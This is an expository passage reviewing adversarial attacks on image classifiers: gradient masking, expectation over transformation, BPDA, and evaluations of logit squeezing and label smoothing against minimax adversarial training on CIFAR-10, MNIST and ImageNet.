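The original evaluation already contained evidence that the 80% was too high. Buckman and colleagues had also run a transfer attack, using images computed on a conventional adversarially trained model, which cut the thermometer-encoded model's accuracy to 67%. Worst-case accuracy therefore could not exceed 67%, and LS-PGA had missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the test images. The later result of 30% raises that figure to at least 50%.

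### Stochastic gradients

A defense that makes random choices at test time gives a different gradient on every run, and a step computed for one choice may be useless for the next. An attacker who knows the distribution T of random transformations t, but not which one the defender will draw, can aim at the average instead. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which a few samples can estimate:

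$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

This technique is called expectation over transformation. It multiplies the cost of each attack step by k, the number of samples.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it with zeros to 331 pixels at a random position. The defense needs no retraining and almost no extra computation, and an Inception v3 network kept 97.3% of its correct answers on clean images. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest attack would consider all of them, but they called this "computationally impossible" and said it "may not even converge", so they attacked a fixed set of 21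 combinations instead.

On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% on those 21 combinations but only to 62.9% on freshly drawn ones, because it had overfitted to the fixed set. The single-step attack, at a budget of 10/255, reduced accuracy on fresh combinations further, to 32.8%.

Athalye and colleagues drew new random combinations at each step of the attack and averaged their gradients. This estimates the average gradient over all 12,528 combinations, so the attack does not have to defeat each one separately. Accuracy fell to 0.0% at the smaller budget of 0.031, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten random draws.

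Randomisation combined with ensemble adversarial training came second of 107 defenses in a public 2017 contest with 156 attacks, while ensemble adversarial training alone came 56th. Athalye and colleagues' 0.0% is for an ordinary network with randomisation, and they gave no figure for the combination. The combination resisted the attacks entered in the contest, but this is much weaker evidence than a test that averages gradients over the defense's random choices.

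*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) adds randomness inside an already trained network. Dhillon and colleagues reasoned from game theory that the best strategy against an opponent generally involves chance. In each layer, the defense makes r random draws, picking unit j with probability p_j, which is proportional to the size of the unit's output. It sets units that were never drawn to zero and divides the rest by their chance of selection, 1 − (1 − p_j)^r, to keep the average output the same. Dhillon and colleagues tested the defense mostly with a single-step attack, and also with an iterative attack that they described as computationally demanding and noisy. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per attack step, fixed a numerical fault caused by division by numbers near zero, and reported 0% accuracy at ε =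 0.031.

That result rested on a faulty re-implementation, which left out a step in which the original defense averages its output over many runs of the network. Without the averaging, it needed twice as many draws per layer to reach the right accuracy on clean images, which weakened the defense. Dhillon, who worked on the defense, and Carlini, who worked on the attack, found in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) that the published attack did not work against a correct version. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it produced its target class less than half the time.

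They then tried a transfer attack with images computed on the same network without the pruning, and it succeeded 70% of the time. This suggested a better attack, which runs the real defense forwards but takes its gradients from the unpruned network. That attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original verdict was right, but the published evidence for it had been wrong for two years. Dhillon and Carlini note that the error was found only because both teams had released their code. They also warn that carelessly applying BPDA often makes an attack worse, because BPDA uses a gradient that is incorrect by design.

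### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defenses run a long computation on the image before classifying it. To differentiate through 200 successive steps, an attacker multiplies 200 sets of derivatives, which can make the gradient too small or too large to be much use for an attack. A gradient that shrinks by 10% at each step ends up at 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, of its original size, and one that grows by 10% at each step ends up about 190 million times larger.

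*PixelDefend* (2017) describes a defense that replaces each colour value in turn with the most probable nearby value, according to a generative model of ordinary images. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it scored 46%, compared with 32% for the paper's own version of iterative adversarial training. Combined with single-step adversarial training, it scored 70%. The designers attacked the whole system, but the gradients vanished and the "adversarial" images came out identical to the originals. The attack took about 10 hours for 100 images. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system were hard to find, but promised to release their code and invited attacks.

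Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend using BPDA with the identity, which skips the defense's long computation on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to a minimax-trained model made it no more robust. They also reject attack time as evidence of security. A defense is no more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

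*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of a digit. To classify an image x, the defense searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points, and passes G(z) to the classifier. This is meant to remove the adversarial change, because the generator should produce only normal-looking digits. Accuracy on MNIST stayed between 91.6% and 98.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, while adversarial training scored between 1% and 28%. That baseline was trained only on single-step attacks, so the comparison provides little evidence about minimax training.

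Athalye and colleagues answered with a change of variables. Suppose a defense g moves every image to the nearest member of some set. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h that produces only members of that set, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and searches over z. The gradient then passes through h once and never through g. For Defense-GAN the generator itself can serve as h, and the attack solves

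$$\min_z\; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated image close to x. The second, weighted by c, is small when the classifier gets the image wrong. This attack found an adversarial digit every time, with an average distortion of 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for an unprotected classifier. The generator can therefore produce images that fool the classifier.

But these adversarial digits often did not fool Defense-GAN as implemented, because its imperfect search for the closest z moved many of them to other images, which the classifier then got right. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which left 55% accuracy. They argue that the principle behind the defense offers no protection, and that only its inexact search keeps the best attack from working. That is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it on the real system, so nobody knows how much of the remaining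 55% is real robustness. Defense-GAN was also not accurate enough to use on CIFAR-10, so there is no direct comparison with minimax training there.

### Four warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list four results that suggest gradient masking. In each of them, an attack does worse than it should.

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, its search has probably got stuck. The randomisation defense shows this sign, with 32.8% accuracy under the single-step attack and 62.9% under the iterative one, although the two attacks measured distance differently.
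- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. Someone with full access to the model can do everything that a black-box attacker can. Thermometer encoding and stochastic activation pruning both failed this check.
- An attack with no limit on distortion does not reach 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. The attack in the Defense-GAN paper had no distortion limit but left at least 91.6% accuracy.
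- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. If blind trials (100,000 or more) within the budget turn one up, the gradient was leading the attack away from it.

A positive result on any of these checks shows that the attack falls short, but not by how much. Passing all four is weaker evidence. Athalye and colleagues say the signs may not cover every case, though every defense they knew of that masked gradients showed at least one.

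Mądry and colleagues had run all of these checks on minimax training in their original evaluation. Athalye and colleagues believed minimax training does not obfuscate gradients, because ordinary gradient attacks on it succeed on part of the test set, but they could not rule out that a better attack would lower the 47%. They also cautioned that training only on ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection under other norms.

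"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" recommends that designers of future defenses finish by testing against an adaptive attack, one built after the defense is fixed and with full knowledge of it. If the designer then changes a setting to stop that attack, the result is a new defense and needs a new adaptive attack.

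## Logit squeezing and the claim to replace adversarial training, 2018–2019

Most of the ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke contained a step that spoiled the gradient, such as rounding or a random draw. In March 2018, researchers at Google Brain proposed several defenses without such a step. They change only the training loss, so the finished classifier is an ordinary network whose gradient an attacker can compute exactly. A follow-up paper tested whether two of these changes, combined with random noise, could replace minimax training. It reported a higher score on CIFAR-10 than minimax training, with a quarter of the computation.

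### Four changes to the training loss

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, set out to scale minimax training to ImageNet, which nobody had yet done successfully. They also added a new term to the loss. Minimax training teaches a model that an attacked picture of a cat is still a cat, but not that it is nearly the same picture as the original. Adversarial logit pairing adds this information by penalising differences between the two sets of logits:

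$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i) \right\|_2^2$$

J is the usual adversarial training loss on a batch of m images, f(x) is the list of logits for image x, x̃ is the attacked version of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method still runs an attack for every batch, so it saves no computation.

To see how much the pairing itself contributed, Kannan and colleagues also paired clean images at random. This variant, clean logit pairing, needs no attack:

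$$J_{\text{clean}} + \frac{2\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \left\| f(x_i) - f(x_{i+m/2}) \right\|_2^2$$

It is an odd thing to ask of a classifier, since the two images usually belong to different classes. To their surprise, it produced high robustness scores on two datasets. They guessed that the penalty worked by keeping the logits small, and tested the guess by penalising the size of the logits directly. They called this logit squeezing. The follow-up paper writes it as

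$$\sum_{k} L(\theta, x_k, y_k) + \beta \left\| Z \right\|_F$$

where Z holds all the logits for the batch and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Label smoothing is an older technique that reaches a similar result through the labels. With N classes and a smoothing strength α, it replaces the usual label y, which gives probability 1 to the true class, by

$$y_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

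For ten classes and α = 0.95, the smoothed label gives the true class 14.5% and every other class 9.5%. The loss is lowest when the model outputs exactly these probabilities, which requires a logit gap of only 0.42, or ln(0.145/0.095). Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that without smoothing or squeezing the best possible logits are infinite, so training keeps pushing them apart.

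All three alternatives to adversarial training take about as much compute as ordinary training. Kannan and colleagues got their best results by also adding Gaussian noise to the training images. On MNIST, logit squeezing with noise kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean logit pairing kept 39.1%, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training. These gaps were small enough for the researchers to hope for defenses that would be "essentially free".

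### The ImageNet claim for adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues' headline result was for adversarial logit pairing, the variant that needs more compute. Under targeted attacks on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255, it kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training. The attacks took at most ten steps of up to 2/255 each, so they could move a colour value by at most 20/255. The allowed range for each value is 32/255 wide, so a value that starts near the bottom cannot reach the top in ten steps. Kannan and colleagues warned that they had no proof of robustness and that someone might develop attacks against their work.

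Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that the Google team had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 significantly degraded its accuracy. A targeted attack with up to 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen class 98.6% of the time. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An undefended network also scored roughly 0% at this budget, though the attack needed fewer steps to defeat it.

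Engstrom and colleagues point to two departures from the minimax objective, which trains only on the worst allowed version of each image. The loss included a term for clean images, and the attack used during training aimed at one particular wrong class instead of looking for the change that raised the loss most. A model trained against such an attack can learn to resist changes that target one class and still misclassify images changed in other ways.

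The defense's designers acknowledged the result but replied privately that the scores in their paper came from other, unreleased models, so the 0.6% does not strictly refute the 27.9%. Mosbach and colleagues also note that the released model was trained with only clean images in its classification loss, while the paper mainly recommended a mix of clean and attacked images.

### Logit gap divided by gradient gap

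In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) argued for defenses that require less computation than adversarial training. They began by asking what adversarial training does to a network, hoping to reproduce its effect more efficiently. Shafahi also led the work on "free" adversarial training. Li's (2020) reading notes, *Adversarial Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, list the 2019 paper as withdrawn from ICLR 2019.

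Let z_y be the logit of the true class and z_j that of another class. If the logits were linear functions of the image, the most damaging change of size ε would move every input value by ε in the direction that shrinks the difference between them. The difference would then fall by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. It reaches zero, and the answer changes, at

$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\left\| \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \right\|_1}$$

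Shafahi and colleagues call the numerator the logit gap and the denominator the gradient gap. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a logit gap of 3 and an average gradient difference of 0.05 across its 3,072 input values. The gradient gap is then 153.6 and ε_L is 0.0195, about 5/255, so an attack with a budget of 8/255 succeeds. If training halves the logit gap but cuts the gradient gap to a quarter, ε_L doubles to about 10/255 and the same attack fails.

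Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrank the logit gap, contrary to what one might expect, but shrank the gradient gap much more. They therefore proposed shrinking the logits directly, hoping that the gradients would shrink too.

The formula also shows why squeezing the logits need not work. Dividing every logit by ten divides both gaps by ten and leaves ε_L unchanged. Squeezing helps only if it changes the function's shape as well as its scale. In the paper's MNIST experiments, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 0% with label smoothing alone (α = 0.2), about 12% with noise alone, and 77% with both. Kanai and colleagues later found another case of small logits without robustness. They capped the logits with a bounded function, and the network remained vulnerable wherever the values entering that function were large.

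A more serious problem is that ε_L depends only on the gradient at the original image. In a hypothetical model, a logit gap of 3 might shrink by 0.1 for each 1/255 of change near the image, which puts ε_L at 30/255. But if the gap shrinks by 1 for each 1/255 once the change exceeds 3/255, it reaches zero at 5.7/255. A model whose logit gap shrinks slowly near each image and quickly further out gets a high ε_L without being robust.

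Shafahi and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with measured accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the formula predicted 54.97%. The measured accuracy was 56.22% and 55.57% with two losses under a single-step attack, which follows the same gradient as the formula. Shafahi and colleagues considered this good agreement, but under 20-step PGD the model's accuracy was 45.84% and 46.90%. For the adversarially trained MNIST model, where the perturbation budget is much larger, the formula predicted 56.73% and the measured accuracy was 95.25%. So ε_L roughly predicts a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under a single-step attack, but is a poor guide to its accuracy under stronger attacks.

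### The CIFAR-10 scores

The main experiment trained a large network with β = 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 30 on the 0–255 scale, then compared it with the model of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 8/255. One version of the attack raised the cross-entropy loss, and the other used a loss based on the logits, following Carlini and Wagner.

| Test | Logit squeezing with noise | Minimax training |
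|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.49% | 87.25% |
| Single step, cross-entropy | 72.08% | 56.22% |
| 20-step PGD, cross-entropy | 52.30% | 45.84% |
| 20-step PGD, logits | 49.73% | 46.90% |

Logit squeezing leads in every row. Its lead shrinks as the attack improves, from 16 points against a single step to 6 and then 3 against 20 steps.

Label smoothing was more sensitive to the choice of loss. With α = 0.95 and the same noise, a network kept 53.93% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 40.68% under the attack on logits. This is probably because the smoothed model gives all nine wrong classes nearly equal probability, so the cross-entropy gradient pushes towards their average, while the attack on logits targets the wrong class with the highest logit. The cross-entropy gradient is large enough but points in a poor direction, unlike in defensive distillation, where huge logits made the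 gradient vanish.

Goibert (2019) made a similar claim in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reporting that several kinds of label smoothing improved robustness to four standard attacks without lengthening training.

### What the stronger tests showed

Shafahi and colleagues knew about gradient masking and ran extra tests on the squeezed model. They increased the number of steps in the attack on logits:

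| PGD steps | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.73% | 45.33% | 42.36% | 41.58% | 40.94% |

After 40 attack steps, the squeezed model's accuracy is already below the 46.90% that the minimax-trained model kept after 20. No longer run is reported for the minimax-trained model, but one would probably have changed its accuracy little. In a similar experiment in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019), a minimax-trained network's accuracy went from 45.3% at 20 steps to 45.2% at 1,000. Even Croce and Hein's stronger attacks left Mądry and colleagues' model at 44.04%.

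Shafahi and colleagues concede that their model is less robust than the adversarially trained one against such long attacks. They describe the fall as slight, but it is almost nine points, three times the lead in their introduction, which still gives "≈50%" against "≈47%".

They also tested restarts, running the cross-entropy attack from nine different starting points. This lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%, where it levelled off. A single run of the attack on logits had already lowered accuracy further, to 49.73%, but they did not report restarts for that stronger attack, or for runs longer than 20 steps.

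Their last check was whether an attack with no limit on distortion always succeeds, since Athalye and colleagues list failure as a warning sign. The attack did eventually succeed, reducing accuracy to 0.00% after 200 steps at a budget of 255/255. At 50/255, about six times the budget they claimed robustness for, 14.48% of the images survived a 30-step attack. At 150/255 an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, but 0.22% of images still survived 50 steps. Passing this test shows that the gradient is of some use to an attacker, but it is very little evidence of how many adversarial images the attack misses at 8/255.

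The full results contain a worse sign, where one label-smoothed network (α = 0.9) had 2.04% accuracy under the single-step attack but 33.89% under the 20-step attack. Its accuracy on adversarial images transferred from another model was 10.07%, about what guessing would give, so something may have gone wrong in that run. If the numbers are right, the 20-step attack missed adversarial examples for about 32% of the test images.

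On CIFAR-100, the baseline was easier to beat because it had trained against an attack with only two steps. The squeezed model was 37.08% accurate under 7-step PGD and 26.00% under 200 steps, compared with 20.08% and 16.50% for the baseline. A version with half as much training led the baseline by 10.6 points at 7 steps but only 1.6 at 200. These attacks used only the cross-entropy loss, which had been the weaker one against the squeezed model on CIFAR-10.

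### The reversal at ε = 16

Mosbach and colleagues gave the cheap methods a harder test in 2018. Kannan and colleagues had not released models trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, with noise, as the original paper recommended. They first searched for the step size and number of steps that did most damage, then repeated the attack from many random starting points. Their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 16/255, on 1,000 test images, were:

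| Training | Clean | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| **Logit squeezing** | **81.7%** | **27.0%** | **7.0%** | **1.7%** |
| **Minimax training** | **65.7%** | **16.0%** | **7.6%** | **6.7%** |

Under the default attack, logit squeezing scores 11 points higher than minimax training and has much better clean accuracy. When the attack uses 400 larger steps, the two score about the same. With 100 restarts, the squeezed network still classifies 17 of the 1,000 images correctly, compared with 67 for the minimax-trained one.

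Neither network changed between the columns. The stronger attack found adversarial examples for another 25.3% of the images on the squeezed network and another 9.3% on the minimax-trained one, so the default attack had missed at least that many on each. The 16-point difference between these figures moved the squeezed network from 11 points ahead to 5 points behind.

Minimax training also does poorly here. Its accuracy of 6.7% under attack is too low to be useful, and it lowered the network's clean accuracy by 17 points. The budget is twice the usual one and the network is small, but the table does establish how the two methods rank.

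The two methods differ much more clearly on MNIST. At a budget of 0.3, logit squeezing's accuracy fell from 70.6% under the default attack to 39.0% with more and larger steps, and to 5.0% with 10,000 restarts. Under the same attacks, minimax training's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.7% and then to 88.0%.

Adversarial logit pairing, the pairing method that takes more computation, also lost its lead under a stronger attack on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. A model that Kannan and colleagues had released had 31.8% accuracy under the default attack, compared with 25.5% for a network that Mosbach and colleagues trained only on attacked images. Under the strong attack, the released model's accuracy fell to 3.6% and the other network's to 16.3%. The released model had the advantage of starting from a network trained on the full ImageNet.

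### Why the attack gets stuck

To see what was stopping PGD, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around an image along two random directions. For networks trained with logit squeezing or logit pairing, the plot could have many separate peaks. PGD always steps uphill, so it can climb the nearest peak and stay there, repeatedly overshooting the top and stepping back. If the loss at that peak is too low to change the network's prediction, the image counts as robust, although a higher peak may lie elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

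The two changes to the attack address this problem. Larger steps can jump over a dip between peaks, and restarts may start the attack on the slope of a higher one. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times around single MNIST images on a network trained with clean logit pairing and recorded the final loss each time. They marked a loss of −ln 0.1, about 2.3, above which the model must be wrong, because the true class has a probability below 10% and at least one of the other nine must have more than 10%. For some images, only runs with a good starting point exceeded that loss.

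SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from the model's outputs at many nearby points instead of computing the gradient, did not solve the problem, because an estimated slope leads to the same false peaks as an exact one. From one starting point, SPSA left the squeezed MNIST network at 54.1% accuracy, far above the 5.0% that PGD reached with restarts.

The reason training produces such a surface is less clear. Plausibly, nothing in these defenses' training objectives prevents it. Minimax training uses attacked images at every update, whereas the penalties apply to clean or randomly disturbed images, and random noise almost never resembles an attack. A change of 8/255 in every input value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, all in one direction. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30/255 is much longer overall, but it typically moves the image only about 0.12 along any particular direction,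 one-fifteenth as far. The network can therefore learn to perform well under noise while the loss rises steeply along the few directions an attacker would choose.

Shafahi and colleagues made similar plots for eight images on their own squeezed network and saw no distortion. They added that more PGD steps did not substantially affect accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with their nine-point fall. Their network may still have had a smoother surface than the ones Mosbach and colleagues trained, but a plot along two random directions cannot establish this, since the input space has 3,072 dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues also found that the loss barely changed along a random direction but changed greatly along the adversarial one.

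### How far the result carries over to ε = 8

The reversal at 16/255 is not a direct re-test of Shafahi and colleagues' model, because the perturbation budget was twice as large, the network was much smaller, the noise was weaker (about 15 on the 0–255 scale instead of 20 or 30) and the squeezing penalty had a different strength. The best measured figure for the original model is still the 40.94% that Shafahi and colleagues reported, which is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

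Other researchers tested the same methods at or near the usual perturbation budget, though without Gaussian noise. Summers and Dinneen trained a CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing alone and attacked it at a budget of 0.03. Its accuracy was 49.4% after 5 PGD steps, 41.7% after 10, 34.4% after 20 and 7.2% after 1,000. It trailed minimax training by less than two points at 5 steps and by 38 points at 1,000. On CIFAR-100, the label-smoothed network's accuracy was 0.2% after 20 steps.

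Kanai and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with five restarts. When the attack targeted particular wrong classes, it reduced the accuracy of both logit squeezing and label smoothing to 0.0% on two networks, while minimax training kept 46.1% and 51.6%. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also concludes that label smoothing gives no real or stable robustness, and that larger steps, restarts and different starting points are most important for breaking it.

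Kanai and colleagues nevertheless argue that small logits do more than hide the gradient. Their evidence comes from Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help the attack, and uses no gradient, even an estimated one. Under this attack, the smaller of their networks kept 20.1% accuracy with logit squeezing and 27.6% with label smoothing, compared with 0.3% with ordinary training. So both methods make adversarial examples harder to find by random search. But Kanai and colleagues tuned the strength of each method separately for each attack, apparently keeping the best of five settings. If the best setting scored 0.0% under the targeted attack, all five did, including those that did well against Square Attack. Adversarial examples therefore existed for practically every image, including the 20% to 28% for which Square Attack found none.

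Noise made the regularisers effective in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, so these results leave some doubt about the combination. But a model that loses nine points to extra steps alone would very likely lose more to long attacks with restarts and specific targets. Its true worst-case accuracy is probably well below 40.94%.

### Clean accuracy, training time and transferred attacks

Shafahi and colleagues conceded the point about long attacks, then listed four advantages of the squeezed model: higher clean accuracy, much faster training, better scores against single-step attacks, and better scores against attacks transferred from another model.

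The first two hold up. The squeezed model was about three points more accurate on clean images. Minimax training ran for 80,000 iterations, which took as much computation as 640,000 ordinary ones. The squeezed model trained for 160,000 iterations, so it needed a quarter of the computation. On CIFAR-100 the saving was smaller, 28.8 hours against 34.3, because the two-step baseline needed fairly little computation. The score against single-step attacks means much less, because a white-box attacker can take a thousand steps instead of one.

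Shafahi and colleagues' best label-smoothed network kept about 73% accuracy against transferred PGD images, compared with the 64% they list for Mądry and colleagues' model. They copied the 64% from the original paper, which used different attack images. They generated their own images on a public adversarially trained network, and such images may fool similarly trained networks more often than others.

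In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, the ranking of label smoothing and minimax training depended on which network the attack images were computed on. Label smoothing had the higher accuracy, 75.6% to 58.0%, when the images came from a minimax-trained network, but the lower accuracy, 66.7% to 69.8%, when they came from an ordinary network. Across the five source networks they tried, though, the lowest accuracy was 66.7% for label smoothing and 55.7% for minimax training. Label smoothing still kept 60.8% accuracy when they computed the images with 1,000 steps on another label-smoothed network.

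This is a real advantage against an attacker who can neither see the model nor query it, the black-box threat model that Kannan and colleagues used. It disappears once the attacker can send queries, which most deployed classifiers answer. Square Attack needs only the model's outputs. With 5,000 queries per image, it reduced the accuracy of Kanai and colleagues' two networks to 27.6% and 38.4% with label smoothing, and to 54.5% and 59.7% with minimax training.

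### Logit methods on top of minimax training

The evidence is kinder to these methods as additions to minimax training. Summers and Dinneen found that adversarial logit pairing is partly logit squeezing in disguise. Writing z for the clean logits and z̃ for the attacked ones, the pairing penalty expands to

$$\left\| z-\tilde{z} \right\|^2 = \left\| z \right\|^2 - 2\,z^{\top}\tilde{z} + \left\| \tilde{z} \right\|^2$$

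The first and last terms penalise large logits, and only the middle one rewards similarity. Adding a plain squeezing penalty to minimax training recovered slightly more than half of the gain from pairing.

They then combined pairing, squeezing, label smoothing and blended training images with minimax training. On CIFAR-10, the combination had 51.1% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD, against 45.2% for minimax training alone. Under SPSA the gap narrowed to 47.9% against 45.4%, which they interpreted as a sign of some gradient masking alongside a real gain. The combination also lowered clean accuracy by seven points.

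Mosbach and colleagues found mixed effects from adversarial logit pairing. Adding it to training on half clean and half attacked images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under their strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5%. Adding it to training on attacked images alone lowered that accuracy from 6.7% to 6.4%. They could not tell whether the gain was real or came from a distorted loss surface that made even their strongest attack fail.

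In Kanai and colleagues' targeted test, adding logit squeezing to minimax training changed the score from 46.1% to 47.4% on one network and from 51.6% to 51.4% on the other. Label smoothing gave 47.6% and 52.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), however, reports that label smoothing made an adversarially trained model less robust when applied to extra unlabelled training images.

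A method called TRADES scored highest in Kanai and colleagues' targeted test, at 49.9% and 53.8%. It penalises differences between a model's predicted probabilities on clean and attacked images, much as adversarial logit pairing does with logits, and it runs a ten-step attack for every training batch.

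## Unequal budgets, weak baselines and the cheap methods that held up

A cheap defense can outscore minimax training without obscuring gradients if the comparison is uneven. It may have been tested with smaller changes to the image, fewer attack steps or a less informed attacker. The minimax-trained network may also have had poor training settings. Any of these differences can move a score by more than the few points that often separate published defenses. Two cheap methods kept their scores under stronger attacks, and both still train on attacked images.

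### Different perturbation budgets

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.015, cascade adversarial training has a published score of 16%, while Athalye and colleagues put minimax training above 70%, a gap of at least 54 points. The gap looks like only 31 points if the 16% is compared with minimax training's score of 47%, which was measured at a larger budget of 0.031.

Changing the norm can have a similar effect. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) ran minimax training on CIFAR-10 under two threat models. Their best accuracy under attack was 56.8% for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and 71.6% for ℓ2 changes of 128/255 (the common budget of 0.5). The 15-point difference doesn't show which network is more robust, because the two accuracies were measured under different threat models.

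### Too little attack computation

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues call an attack's shortfall the model's "obscurity" to that attack. They advise designers to ask in advance whether their evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if the model had any.

To get past defenses with useless gradients, they used SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs. SPSA draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, then compares the attack's loss J a small distance c along v and against it:

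$$g = \frac{J(x + cv) - J(x - cv)}{2c}\, v$$

The average of g over many draws estimates the slope. Because c is a finite distance, the estimate can reveal a direction that the exact gradient misses, but each attack step requires running the model many times.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their version of PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under the strongest attack from its original evaluation and about 10% under SPSA. Because SPSA took so much computation here, they warn that a larger attack budget might find still more adversarial examples. SPSA added little against their minimax-trained network, which scored 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. It succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images.

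A simpler way to spend more computation is to restart the same attack. If one run finds an adversarial example for an image with probability q, then n independent runs find one with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

For q = 0.5%, a single run nearly always fails. The chance that at least one run succeeds is 39% with 100 runs and 99.3% with 1,000.

In a hypothetical comparison, every image has an adversarial example on network A, but each attack run has only a 0.5% chance of finding it. On network B, half the images have no adversarial example, and each run has a 90% chance of finding one for any given image in the other half.

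| Runs per image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 50.0% |

Even 100 restarts leave the ranking the wrong way round.

Few evaluations use 1,000 restarts because they require so much computation. A thousand runs of 20-step PGD on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take up to 200 million forward and backward passes through the network. Training on the 50,000 training images for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with a 7-step attack takes 80 million. An evaluator can drop each image once a run succeeds, but images that survive need all 1,000 runs.

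Restarts also help only if the attack can succeed from some starting points. When the gradient has vanished, PGD stays at its random starting point, so q is the chance that random noise fools the model. That chance is usually tiny, so the evaluator needs a different loss or a different attack.

### Attackers who know too little

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defenses against attackers who could not see the model's weights. Such an attacker sends training images to the defended model, records its outputs, and trains another network to imitate it. They then compute adversarial images on the imitation and submit them to the real model. The paper varied how much of the original training data the attacker had, from 1% to 100%.

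The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack that did the most damage to an undefended network, for four of the nine defenses:

| Defense | Clean | 1% of data | 25% of data | 100% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 79.3% | 59.7% | 25.9% |
| Error-correcting output codes (several networks jointly output a codeword) | 89.1% | 93.3% | 41.4% | 22.9% |
| k-winners-take-all (a discontinuous activation function) | 87.5% | 77.5% | 33.9% | 13.5% |
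| The Odds are Odd (a statistical test on noisy copies) | 71.4% | 89.7% | 75.8% | 57.8% |
| Buffer Zones (a unanimous vote of several networks) | 75.7% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 92.6% |

Error-correcting output codes beat the undefended network by 14 points against the weakest attacker. They trail it by 18 points against an attacker with a quarter of the data, and by 3 against the strongest. A designer who tested only the weakest attacker would report a real gain that disappears once the attacker collects more data.

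Seven of the nine defenses improved on the undefended network by less than 25 points under every attack from the best-informed attacker. The two exceptions on CIFAR-10 (the last two rows) can reject an input as suspicious. A rejected attack counts as a success for the defense, so its score can exceed its clean accuracy. Both defenses lose 17 to 21 points of accuracy on clean images. Rejections also leave the attacker with fewer labelled images for training the imitation. Since none of these attackers sees the weights, the scores are upper bounds on how the defenses would score against an attacker who does.

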